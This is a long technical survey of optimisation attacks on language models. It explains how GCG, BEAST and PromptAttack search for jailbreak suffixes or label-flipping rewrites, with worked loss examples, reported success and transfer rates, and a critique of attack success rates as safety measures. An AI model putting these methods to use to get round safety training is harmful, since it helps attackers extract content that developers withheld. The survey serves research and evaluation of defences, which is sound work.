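# Optimisation attacks on large language models (GCG, PromptAttack, BEAST) and why they do not measure the safety of multi-stage systems

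## What an optimisation attack on a language model is

An optimisation attack on a large language model is an automated search for an input that makes the model give either an answer its developer trained it to withhold or a mistaken answer. A program changes part of the input text, checks whether the change helped, and repeats. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), PromptAttack and BEAST (Beam Search-based Adversarial Attack) are three such attacks that appeared between July 2023 and February 2024. They differ in their aims and in how much access to the model they need.

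Researchers usually report the result of such an attack as the share of attempts that worked. This share is often high, but it is not a reliable measure of a chatbot's safety, because it normally describes a single model, and a product may surround its model with filters, search tools and checks.

### Tokens, chat templates and refusals

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often only parts of words, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for two models whose weights anyone can download. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. This repeats until the answer is complete, so anyone who can change the probabilities can change the answer.

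A chat template normally wraps a user's message in other text before it reaches a chat model, with special tokens to mark where each message begins and ends and labels to show who wrote it. In OpenAI's example for gpt-oss, the input contains a system message with the date and a reasoning setting, a developer message that asks for a friendly tone and describes a weather-lookup tool, the user's question about the weather in San Francisco, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from that marker, typically writing some reasoning in a separate channel and then the answer for the user. An ordinary user, and so an ordinary attacker, controls only the question about the weather.

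Developers most commonly make unwanted answers unlikely through refusal training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's traditional approach, in which the model learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the intent that the prompt suggested. This boundary was brittle. Given two prompts that asked for the same hazardous technical details in different words, OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutral-sounding one and refused the other. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead based the reward on the model's output. The reward is the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness, so a clearly unsafe answer gets a reward of zero however helpful it is. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a similar shift in the wider research, from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

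A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks were easier to define when the model had only two possible responses.

### The attack as a search

An optimisation attack needs an editable part of the input, a loss to minimise, a procedure for choosing the next change, a budget, and a rule for deciding whether the result counts as a success.

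GCG and BEAST change only an adversarial suffix, a run of extra tokens after the request. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GCG, used a suffix of 20 tokens. With a vocabulary as large as that of gpt-oss, there are about 10^106 possible suffixes of that length. No search can try them all, so an attack's success depends heavily on how it selects which changes to try.

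The loss tells the search whether a change helped. The attacker picks a target, a short text that the model should produce, and takes the negative logarithm of its probability. For an input x and a target of H tokens, t₁ to t_H, the loss is

L(x) = −log p(t₁ | x) − log p(t₂ | x, t₁) − … − log p(t_H | x, t₁, …, t_{H−1})

Suppose a user types "Suggest a fruit" and a prankster wants the model to reply "Try a quince", which we treat as three tokens. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes the model has already produced the earlier words of the target reply.

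| Input | "Try" | "a" | "quince" | Whole target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a fruit | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| Suggest a fruit for old-fashioned jelly | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 3.22 |

The probability of the whole target is the product of the three probabilities, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that product. The longer input cuts the loss by 3.69, of which 3.00 comes from "quince". The search would keep this change and look for another, since a loss of 3.22 means the target still has only a 1 in 25 chance. The added words happen to make sense, but the loss depends only on the three probabilities, so gibberish that produced the same probabilities would have the same loss.

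*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha et al., 2024), the BEAST paper, scores candidates by the target's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, which is 10 for the first row of the table and about 2.9 for the second. For a target of fixed length, perplexity and loss rank all candidates in the same order, so GCG and BEAST in effect minimise the same thing.

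In a jailbreak, the target is usually the start of a compliant reply rather than the forbidden answer itself. Zou and colleagues point out that targeting a full answer would demand one particular wording when many would do, and would tie the attack to one request. They instead target an opening that agrees to the request and restates it, on the theory that a model that has begun this way will continue. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this a proxy objective, and it can be met without achieving the attacker's goal. For example, a suffix that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke would make "Sure" more likely but gain the attacker nothing, which is why Zou and colleagues have the target repeat the request. With models like gpt-oss, if the reasoning comes first, the tokens right after the prompt are not the opening of the answer, so a loss computed there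 does not measure the text the user will read.

The search ends when its budget runs out. The budget may limit the number of steps, the computing time, or the number of inputs the attacker can submit to the target (the query budget). A judge (a person, a fixed rule or another model) then decides whether the output counts as a success. The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successes divided by the number of test cases.

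An ASR means little without the attack's search budget. Sadasivan and colleagues report that BEAST reached 66% against Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, after ten seconds of search per prompt, and 98% after 2.65 minutes. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe every result as a combination of model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge. They argue that two results are directly comparable only if all five match, including settings such as search time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that nobody would declare a new medical treatment better because its two-year survival rate beat the old treatment's three-year rate. They find that such mismatches are common in published ASR comparisons.

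### What the attacker can see

How an attacker can search depends on what comes back from the model. Four levels of access are worth keeping apart.

| Access | What the attacker gets | Method it suits |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The weights, and so the gradients | GCG |
| Score | The model's output probabilities | BEAST |
| Text-only | The text of the reply | PromptAttack |
| Label-only | A final decision, such as true or false, allowed or blocked | None of the three as published |

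GCG needs the model's weights because it uses gradients (the rate at which the loss changes as the input changes) to estimate which token swaps will lower the loss. BEAST doesn't need gradients, but it does need token probabilities, because it draws candidate tokens from the model's next-token distribution and scores them by the probability of the target. PromptAttack needs only ordinary replies, because it prompts the model under attack to rewrite the text.

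Papers classify attacks by the attacker's access in different ways. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argued that label-only attacks should be a separate category because deployed systems rarely reveal confidence scores. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) keeps that category and notes that score-based and label-only attackers both have a limited number of queries. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts attacks into white-box, gray-box and black-box by the attacker's knowledge, and its definition of query access covers both labels and confidences. Hong and colleagues classify access to log probabilities as gray-box. BEAST could therefore be a black-box attack under NIST's definition and a gray-box attack under that of Hong and colleagues.

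Access to scores is also limited. BEAST needs the probability of a target the attacker chose, so a service that reported probabilities only for the words it generated would not be enough. Some services report no probabilities. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes the error that the company's interface returns for GPT-5-series models: log probabilities are not supported with reasoning models.

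An attacker without the necessary access to a model can prepare the attack on another one. Transfer is the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was optimised against. It works best with a universal attack, a single string that succeeds on many different requests. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the suffix then succeeded on 84% of 100 new requests to the same model. They also optimised suffixes on small open models and tried them on commercial ones, counting a success if any of several suffixes worked. The ASR was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. So building an attack can require much more access than using it, but transfer rates vary widely, even among models of the same year.

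### Forbidden answers and wrong labels

GCG and BEAST are used mainly to jailbreak models, while PromptAttack is used to make them fail at classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. In *An LLM can Fool Itself*, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) looked for small rewordings that made the model choose the wrong label. NIST calls this kind of attack evasion.

The two goals put different demands on the altered text. Take the review "The plot is thin, but the cast is a delight", which a person would call positive. If the attacker changes "delight" to "disaster" and the model answers "negative", the model is right, so the attack has failed. The attack shows an error only if the new review means the same as the old one, a requirement known as semantic equivalence. A jailbreak suffix has no original meaning to preserve, but the request before it must keep its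 meaning.

Rando and colleagues attribute the difference to what each kind of attack violates. Whether an image classifier's label is wrong depends on the input. If an attacker turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, "dog" is the correct label. Researchers therefore limited how far an attacker could change each pixel, as a rough guarantee that the picture still showed the same thing. A harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the input, so such a limit would serve no purpose, and jailbreak research almost always lets the attacker write anything. But success is vaguer for jailbreaks, because "harmful" has no formal definition, whereas researchers can compare a label with the known answer.

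PromptAttack also counts as optimisation only in a loose sense, because its users compute no loss. They describe the goal to the model in words, collect its rewrites, and keep one that flips the label and passes an automatic check on how much the text has changed. It belongs with the others because it is still a search over inputs with a budget and a success rule.

The distinction between the methods is not strict either. Sadasivan and colleagues reversed BEAST's objective to make the model's own output less probable. Human raters then judged 52% of Vicuna-7B's answers incorrect on a set of tricky factual questions, up from 37%.

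Success rates from the two kinds of attack cannot be meaningfully ranked against each other because they measure different things. Xu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 75% for PromptAttack on film reviews with GPT-3.5, where success means flipping the model's label. Sadasivan and colleagues report 89% for one minute of BEAST on Vicuna-7B, where success means that a prompt drew at least one reply without a stock refusal phrase.

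### Systems with more than one stage

A composite system is one whose final output depends on several stages. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines the system broadly, including prompts, safety policies, retrieval, memory, tools, monitoring and human operators as well as the model. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the models into their own systems. It warned that some of those systems would need extra safeguards to match the protections around the models OpenAI serves itself.

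A simple case is a chatbot with two filters. The input filter either blocks the user's message or passes it to the model, and the output filter either releases the model's answer or replaces it with a fixed refusal. Hong and colleagues built basic filters of both kinds, partly from word lists, and they treat a defence and the model behind it as a single endpoint to test. A forbidden answer reaches the user only if the message passes the input filter, the model complies, and the answer passes the output filter. The loss that GCG minimises covers only the model's step, so a suffix can score very well on it and still cause the input filter to block the message.

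In a fact-checker that looks things up, the stages are harder to separate. A user submits a claim, say that the Eiffel Tower is taller than the Chrysler Building. A retriever searches a collection of documents and returns a few passages, and a model then judges the claim against those passages and outputs "supported" or "refuted". Rewording the claim changes both the search query and the sentence the model judges. A rewording that fools the model on one set of passages may retrieve a different set, on which the model gets it right. Another rewording may leave the model's judgement sound but make the retriever return nothing relevant. If the user sees only the verdict, the attacker has label-only access to the whole system, even when the judging model's weights are public.

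## 2017 to July 2023: from single-token swaps to GCG

Attackers could easily use gradient descent against image classifiers. The attacker computes which way to change each pixel to make the classifier's answer worse, changes every pixel slightly, and repeats. Text can't be changed this gradually, because no token lies 1% of the way from "jelly" to "tart". Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* that text attacks were weaker as a result. Arguably the best attack on BERT, a widely used language model, cut its accuracy at sorting news stories from 94.2% to 10.6%, while attacks on image models could consistently cut accuracy to zero.

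GCG, which appeared in July 2023, gets around the problem by combining gradients with trial and error. Nearly all its components already existed.

### Estimating a swap without trying it

The obvious way to improve a suffix is to try every single-token swap, measure the loss for each and keep the one with the lowest loss. With 20 suffix tokens and a vocabulary the size of gpt-oss's, this takes about four million runs of the model for one improvement.

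*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to estimate the effect of all those swaps from one run. Inside a model, a token starts out as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for each item in the vocabulary, where the chosen token's entry is 1 and every other entry is 0. The model uses this list to look up the token's embedding, the row of numbers that represents it in all later calculations. Real text only produces entries of 0 or 1, but the arithmetic also works with fractions, so software can compute how fast the loss would change if any one entry rose slightly.

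Swapping token a for token b at position i lowers entry a from 1 to 0 and raises entry b from 0 to 1. If the loss J were a straight line in those entries, the swap would change it by

J(after) − J(before) ≈ ∂J/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂J/∂xᵢ(a)

where xᵢ(b) is the entry for token b in the list at position i. Backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients when developers train a model, gives these derivatives for every token at every position in a single backward pass. The same estimate in terms of embeddings is (e_b − e_a) · gᵢ, where e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the two tokens and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position i. A swap looks promising when it moves the embedding a long way in a direction that helps.

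Ebrahimi and colleagues used this to change single characters in news stories to raise the loss on the correct category. A jailbreak attacker instead tries to lower the loss on a chosen target, so only the sign changes. Altering one letter in a story about Soweto took their classifier from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% in "Sci/Tech". To find several changes that worked together, they ran a beam search that kept the ten most promising partial solutions at each stage, and it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories. Changing whole words was much harder, because the new word also had to mean roughly the same as the old one. They fooled the classifier this way on only 41 film reviews, 2% of those it had got right.

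The method's main weakness is its assumption that the loss changes linearly between the current token and its replacement. A gradient describes the loss only very close to the current input, and a token swap moves the input well beyond that. The loss may fall at first and then rise again, and the estimate would miss the rise.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this by checking the estimates. The program picks one position, uses the gradient to shortlist the k tokens with the best estimates, and runs the model on each of the k altered texts to get its exact score. It keeps the best text and repeats the process. Shortlisting takes about as much compute as one forward and one backward pass, and checking takes k more forward passes. With k at 10 or 100 in the experiments, this took far less compute than trying the whole vocabulary.

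AutoPrompt (2020) was built to find out what a language model had learned, not to attack it. It searched for a string that, placed after a film review, would make the model fill in a blank with a word that matched the review's sentiment. For the model RoBERTa, the best string was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With it, RoBERTa judged 91.4% of test reviews correctly, against 85.2% with a sensible handwritten prompt. This showed that a search over tokens could find gibberish that steered a model better than ordinary English did. The same string was used for every review, an idea that came from work in 2019. In that work, Eric Wallace, who also worked on AutoPrompt, and others searched for short "triggers" that would spoil a model's answer on almost any input.

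### Two attempts to make text continuous

Other researchers tried to bring back the small steps by running gradient descent directly on the embeddings, which requires white-box access. Zou and colleagues, who developed GCG, report that attacking a model this way is fairly trivial. But the resulting embeddings usually match no real tokens, so an attacker cannot enter them into a public chatbot, which accepts only text.

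GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), the method of Guo and colleagues, replaces each token with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The model receives a blend of token embeddings weighted by those probabilities. These weights can change by tiny amounts, so ordinary gradient descent works on them. The Gumbel-softmax adds random noise and pushes each blend towards a single token, so that the blends resemble the real text that the attacker will eventually draw from the probabilities. The match is never exact, and some drawn texts fail even after a successful optimisation, so the attacker draws several and tests each. GBDA cut the accuracy of a BERT news classifier from 95.1% to 2.5%.

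*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain et al., 2023) introduced PEZ, which keeps a continuous embedding for each token in the prompt. At every step, PEZ finds the real tokens nearest to these embeddings, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the continuous embeddings. Earlier methods replaced the embeddings with the nearest real tokens after each step, so they could get stuck when the updates were too small to reach a different token. PEZ lets small updates add up until the nearest token changes. Wen and colleagues built it mainly to find prompts for image generators, such as an eight-token prompt to reproduce the look of a given picture.

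### June 2023: testing the attacks

It was unclear how well any of these methods would work on chat models with refusal training, which were a new kind of target. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried two of them, GBDA and ARCA, in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). ARCA was a refinement of AutoPrompt published earlier that year. The attack could choose up to 30 tokens of the user's message, and it only had to make the model produce a particular toxic phrase one to three tokens long.

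ARCA managed this 84% of the time on GPT-2, an older model with no chat or safety training, when its tokens came after the user's question. On Vicuna, a chat model whose fine-tuning discouraged such output, neither attack succeeded more than 8% of the time. Part of the difficulty was that the chat template puts its own marker immediately before the model's output, where earlier tests had let the attacker control the text.

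A low number like this could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks failed to find adversarial inputs that existed. To distinguish between the two, Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on cases where they knew a working input existed, using GPT-2 and harmless words. GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", for example, but it may close a square bracket instead if the earlier text opened one. They searched huge numbers of short token sequences and found rare continuations of this kind, with a probability of about one in a million, along with at least one input that triggered each. They then tested whether the attacks could find such an input.

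ARCA solved 11.1% of these tests and GBDA 3.1%. Allowing ten times as many tokens raised the scores only to 30.6% and 9.5%. A perfect search would have scored 100%, so the attacks' failure against Vicuna was poor evidence that Vicuna was safe. The tests used only GPT-2, because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much computation, but attacks that do poorly on GPT-2 are unlikely to do better on a harder model.

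In the same paper, Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept images as well as text, where gradient descent on the pixels works normally, and succeeded every time. They conjectured that a better text attack would break text-only models too. GCG did so the following month, in a paper that Carlini and Nasr helped write.

### How GCG works

Like AutoPrompt, GCG uses gradients to shortlist candidates and exact evaluation to choose among them. Its target is the opening of a compliant reply that repeats the request. Carlini and colleagues had already targeted the start of a reply, and they explain that this takes less computation. Scoring a freely written reply means generating it one token at a time and then working backwards through every one of those runs. A fixed opening needs only one run, because the program can feed in the target and read off the probability of each token.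 They also found that a model that had begun with harmful text tended to continue without further help.

The suffix starts as a row of placeholders, such as exclamation marks. Each step of the search then goes as follows.

1. Run the model forwards and backwards once, on the request, the current suffix and the target. This gives a slope for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the suffix.
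2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative slopes. These are the swaps that should lower the loss most if the straight-line estimate holds.
3. Draw B candidates at random. For each one, pick a position, then pick a token from that position's shortlist. Every candidate differs from the current suffix by a single token.
4. Run the model on each candidate and compute its exact loss.
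5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss, and start again from there.

GCG stands for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. It is greedy because it always takes the best available candidate, its coordinates are the token positions, and it uses gradients to shortlist candidates. HotFlip's formula had a second term, the slope for the token already in place. GCG can drop this term because it is the same for every swap at a given position, and GCG never uses slopes to compare positions.

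The published algorithm also does not compare the best candidate with the suffix it replaces, so the loss goes up if every candidate is worse. This is one reason to save the best suffix from the whole run instead of taking the last one.

Zou and colleagues used 20 suffix tokens, k = 256, B = 512 and 500 steps. The shortlists therefore contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, and each step tests at most a tenth of them. The full run evaluates 500 × 512 = 256,000 candidates. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) count 513,000 model evaluations for an attack optimised on two models, which matches 512 candidate evaluations plus one for the gradient at each step, doubled for the two models. They estimate that GCG needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as a typical attack on an image classifier. *Risk Under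 Pressure* (2026) measures computation in arithmetic operations instead.

The only real difference between GCG and AutoPrompt is that AutoPrompt picks one token position before testing any swaps, while GCG spreads its tests across all positions. Zou and colleagues call the change seemingly minor and were surprised by how much it helped.

### One step by hand

Take the request "Suggest a fruit" again, with "Try a quince" as the target. Suppose the suffix has two tokens, both "!" to begin with, and the entire vocabulary has five. To keep the sums easy, let each token's embedding be a single number. If u and v are the embeddings of the two suffix tokens, let the loss be

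L = 4 + 0.1(u − 2)² + 0.3(v − 2)²

This formula is invented, and a real model's would have billions of terms. With "!" in both positions, u and v are 0 and the loss is 5.6, so the target's probability is about 0.4%. The slope there is −0.4 for the first position and −1.2 for the second. Since "!" has an embedding of 0, the estimated change from a swap is the slope times the new token's embedding.

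| New token | Embedding | Position 1: estimated loss | Position 1: exact loss | Position 2: estimated loss | Position 2: exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ! (no change) | 0 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| blue | −1 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| old | 1 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| jelly | 2 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| tart | 4 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 5.6 |

Swapping "tart" into position 2 doesn't reduce the loss, even though the gradient ranks it far ahead of every other swap, with a predicted loss of 0.8. The loss falls as v goes from 0 to 2, then rises back to its starting value as v goes from 2 to 4, and the slope at 0 doesn't reflect that later rise. The estimates for "old" and "blue" are much more accurate because those tokens are closer to where the search started.

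With k = 2, the shortlist for each position is "jelly" and "tart", so there are four possible swaps. With B = 3, GCG tests three draws from them. If the draws are "tart" in position 2, "jelly" in position 1 and "jelly" in position 2, their exact losses are 5.6, 5.2 and 4.4. GCG keeps the last swap, which has the lowest loss. The next step starts from "! jelly", with the target's probability up to about 1.2%.

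HotFlip's rule for a single swap would have chosen "tart" in position 2, which would not have lowered the loss. AutoPrompt would have found the best swap if it had been working on position 2, but on position 1 it could not have got the loss below 5.2. GCG would also have ended the step at 5.2 or worse if the random draw had left out "jelly" in position 2. It never tests "old" in position 2 because the estimate for that swap ranks only third, although its exact loss of 4.7 is lower than that of three of the four shortlisted swaps.

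### One suffix for many requests

The search described so far fits a suffix to one request on one model. To get a universal attack, Zou and colleagues add up the losses for several requests, each with its own target, and look for a single suffix that lowers the total. They also add up the gradients, after scaling each to the same length so that no single request dominates the shortlist.

The GCG paper found that adding requests gradually worked better than starting with all of them at once. The search begins with one request and adds the next only once the suffix works on all those already included.

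Adding models works in the same way. If two models share a tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens), entry 500 in the list stands for the same token in both, so the attack can sum their gradients. Vicuna's 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions meet this condition. An attack on embeddings could not do this, because each model has its own embeddings. Adding models also requires more computation. With 25 requests and two models, finding the exact loss of a single candidate means scoring 50 targets.

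### The original results

Existing benchmarks mostly tested whether a model could be tricked into giving wrong labels, so Zou and colleagues built their own, AdvBench. Half is a set of 500 harmful strings, 3 to 44 tokens long, which the model must reproduce exactly. The other half is a set of 500 harmful instructions, and an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. The researchers wrote 100 strings and 50 instructions themselves, then had a version of Vicuna without safety training produce more in the same style.

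That way of writing a benchmark tends to produce near-duplicate instructions. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) note in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* that 25 of the instructions contain the word "bomb", and they used a more varied subset of 50 for their experiments. The repetition matters most for universal attacks, where researchers optimise a suffix on some instructions and test it on others. If the two groups overlap heavily in content, success on the second is weaker evidence that the suffix generalises.

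The table gives the success rates of GCG and the three older methods. For the last two columns, Zou and colleagues used each method to produce one suffix from 25 instructions, then tried that suffix on 100 others.

| Method | Exact strings, Vicuna-7B | Exact strings, Llama-2-7B-Chat | One suffix, new instructions, Vicuna-7B | One suffix, new instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
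| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 98% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 98% | 84% |

The exact-string results are the clearest evidence that GCG is a better search method than AutoPrompt, because nobody has to judge whether a string matches. With the same number of tests per step, GCG reproduced 88% of the strings on Vicuna, compared with AutoPrompt's 25%, and 57% on Llama-2, compared with 3%. On instructions, where later work disputes how to score success, AutoPrompt matched GCG on Vicuna and fell behind only on Llama-2. Vicuna was easy to jailbreak by 2023 standards, so a high ASR on it is weak evidence that an attack is good.

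The comparison with GBDA and PEZ is less fair than it looks, because GCG used far more computation. Zou and colleagues gave every method 500 steps and 20 tokens, and let GBDA and PEZ start from 16 random points and keep the best result. But a step of GBDA or PEZ is one gradient computation, while a step of GCG is a gradient computation plus 512 further runs of the model. The extra computation probably doesn't explain all of GCG's advantage, since both older methods scored zero on exact strings and ended with far higher losses (2.3 or more on Vicuna, against 0.1 for GCG).

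On Llama-2, GCG also did worse with a separate suffix optimised for each instruction (56% success) than with a shared suffix applied to new instructions (84%). This is surprising, because one would expect a suffix fitted to a single request to work better. Fitting one request closely may lead the search towards tokens that produce the target opening and little else, whereas a suffix that has to serve 25 requests needs a more general effect on the model.

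### Transfer to commercial models

GCG became famous because it worked on models whose weights the researchers had never seen. They optimised two suffixes on the two sizes of Vicuna, and a third on Vicuna together with two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then tested all three suffixes on 388 AdvBench instructions.

| Model | Instruction alone | Best single short suffix | At least one of several suffixes |
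|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

People usually quote the last column, which counts an instruction as a success if any of four suffixes worked (the three short ones or a longer one that joined them together). That is reasonable for an attacker who can try four times, but it nearly doubles the figure for GPT-3.5. The rule for PaLM-2 was even more lenient, because Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies to each prompt and needed only one to comply. The paper gives conflicting figures for GPT-4, 53.6% in the text and 46.9% in the table. The figures here are from the table.

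All five models are now more than three years old, so these results are mainly of historical interest. Even in 2023, the particular suffixes would probably not have worked for long, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw preliminary results before publication. The results showed that a suffix built on small open models could work on large closed ones, which few people had expected.

Zou and colleagues suspected that the attack transferred well to GPT-3.5 and badly to Claude 2 because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT. This made Vicuna in some sense a distilled copy of GPT-3.5, and researchers on image attacks had long known that attacks transfer easily between a model and its copies. If they are right, the figures overstate the general danger, and the low rate on Claude 2 need not mean that Claude 2 was much more robust. They proposed testing the idea by making similar copies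 of Claude and GPT-4. They also mentioned a content filter in front of Claude's chat interface.

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) did something close to this with 20 open models. It found that jailbreaks transferred more reliably between models that represented harmless prompts in similar ways. Training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions made the two more alike and increased transfer between them. This supports the distillation explanation, at least for open models of up to 70 billion parameters. But some pairs of quite dissimilar models also shared weaknesses, so transfer may happen without copying.

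### Too much optimisation

During the run on Vicuna and Guanaco, Zou and colleagues tracked how well the suffix worked on other models. Transfer improved in the first half of the run, as the loss fell steeply, but got worse in the second half, even though the loss continued to edge down. This looks like overfitting, with the late swaps exploiting quirks of the models used in the search that other models don't share. A lower loss therefore doesn't always mean a stronger attack, and an attacker interested in transfer would do better to stop early.

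*AnchorRep* (2026) reports a similar pattern across requests to the same model. Suffixes that ended with a high loss, and so counted as failures, worked on other requests more often than suffixes with a low loss. The most widely effective suffix had a final loss of 2.04 and worked on 93.1% of the requests it had not been built for. On Mistral-7B, suffixes from only ten steps of GCG worked on 30% of other requests. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,200 suffixes for a small Gemma model, each optimised on a single request. Most worked on at least a few other requests, though their strength varied greatly.

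### How GCG has fared since

Later researchers have mostly found transfer weaker and less predictable than the 2023 table suggests. Meade and colleagues repeated the original procedure and tested the resulting suffixes on 13 open models, counting only the increase in harmful replies over the model's rate without a suffix. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4. Among the open models, those trained for safety on human or AI preferences were barely affected. The average increase was zero for Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B. Suffixes also did not transfer between the two sizes of Llama-2.

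The searches were also unreliable. Meade and colleagues optimised three suffixes on both sizes of Llama-2 together, and two of them drew no harmful replies from either model. They say that suffixes that transfer may well exist, and that their results concern how often GCG finds them. That distinction is fair, and Carlini and colleagues had drawn it the year before.

Other evidence supports this. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports transfer rates of 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and 17.0% for GPT-4. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes from a Llama 3.2 model worked better on a less strictly trained Qwen model than suffixes from the Qwen model worked on Llama. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapted GCG to a different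 goal, hiding instructions in documents that an AI agent reads. The attack succeeded in 24.1% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but strings optimised on small models did not transfer to GPT-5.

A universal suffix can also make a model produce the target text without giving the attacker a harmful answer. In tests for *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), two Qwen2.5 models gave compliant answers about unrelated topics, such as Marvel characters or fitness tips. Zou and colleagues had hoped to avoid this failure by making the target repeat the request. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the Qwen replies averaged below 0.05, compared with about 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B under the same attack.

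None of this shows how GCG does when it has the weights of a newer model and needs no transfer at all. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran it directly on three such models with AdvBench instructions, ten times each, and asked GPT-4o to judge the replies. The success rate was 62.6% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% on gpt-oss-20b. On requests for harmful code the last figure rose to 12.3%. (For the two small models, the older rule of looking for stock refusal phrases gave much higher rates.)

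Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack in this way. They may be right, but three models from three developers are weak evidence, because the models differ in safety training as well as size. The search also used only 20,000 evaluations (200 steps of 100 candidates each), compared with 256,000 in the original 2023 search. The target may also have been in the wrong place, since gpt-oss typically reasons before it answers. A longer search with a better-placed target might well do better than 4.0%.

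## 2018 to October 2023: PromptAttack and the requirement to keep the meaning

GCG tries to make a model give an answer that it should have withheld, whereas PromptAttack, which Xu and colleagues released in October 2023, tries to make a model label a rewritten text wrongly. The model's changed answer is an error only if the rewriting has left the correct label the same.

Requiring semantic equivalence is an indirect way to make sure of this. A program has no independent way to find the right label for a new sentence (if it had one, nobody would need the classifier), so it keeps the old label and tries to preserve the meaning. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) note in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that this usually works, but not always. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the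 right label.

How closely the meaning must match also depends on the task. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. From a sentence about a running kid in a red hat, it follows that "A kid is running" but not that "A girl is running", because the kid might be a boy. Replacing "kid" with "girl" would do no harm in most film reviews.

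### Typos and synonyms

PromptAttack took most of its edits from attacks on older and smaller classifiers. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) used five: put a space inside a word, delete a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, replace a character with a lookalike (such as a zero for an "o"), or replace the whole word with one of similar meaning. Typos worked because classifiers of the time usually had a fixed dictionary and treated every word outside it as the same "unknown" word. A typo in "terrible" could therefore hide the most informative word in a review from the classifier, while a person would barely notice. TextBugger fooled Amazon's sentiment analysis service on every film review in the test, and people still understood 94.9% of the altered texts correctly.

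TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, replaces words with synonyms. It needs score access, and it works as follows.

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how far the classifier's confidence in the right label falls. This ranks the words by importance.
2. For the most important word, list up to 50 near neighbours from a set of word embeddings that researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together.
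3. Discard any that are a different part of speech, or that make the whole sentence too different from the original according to a separate sentence-comparison model.
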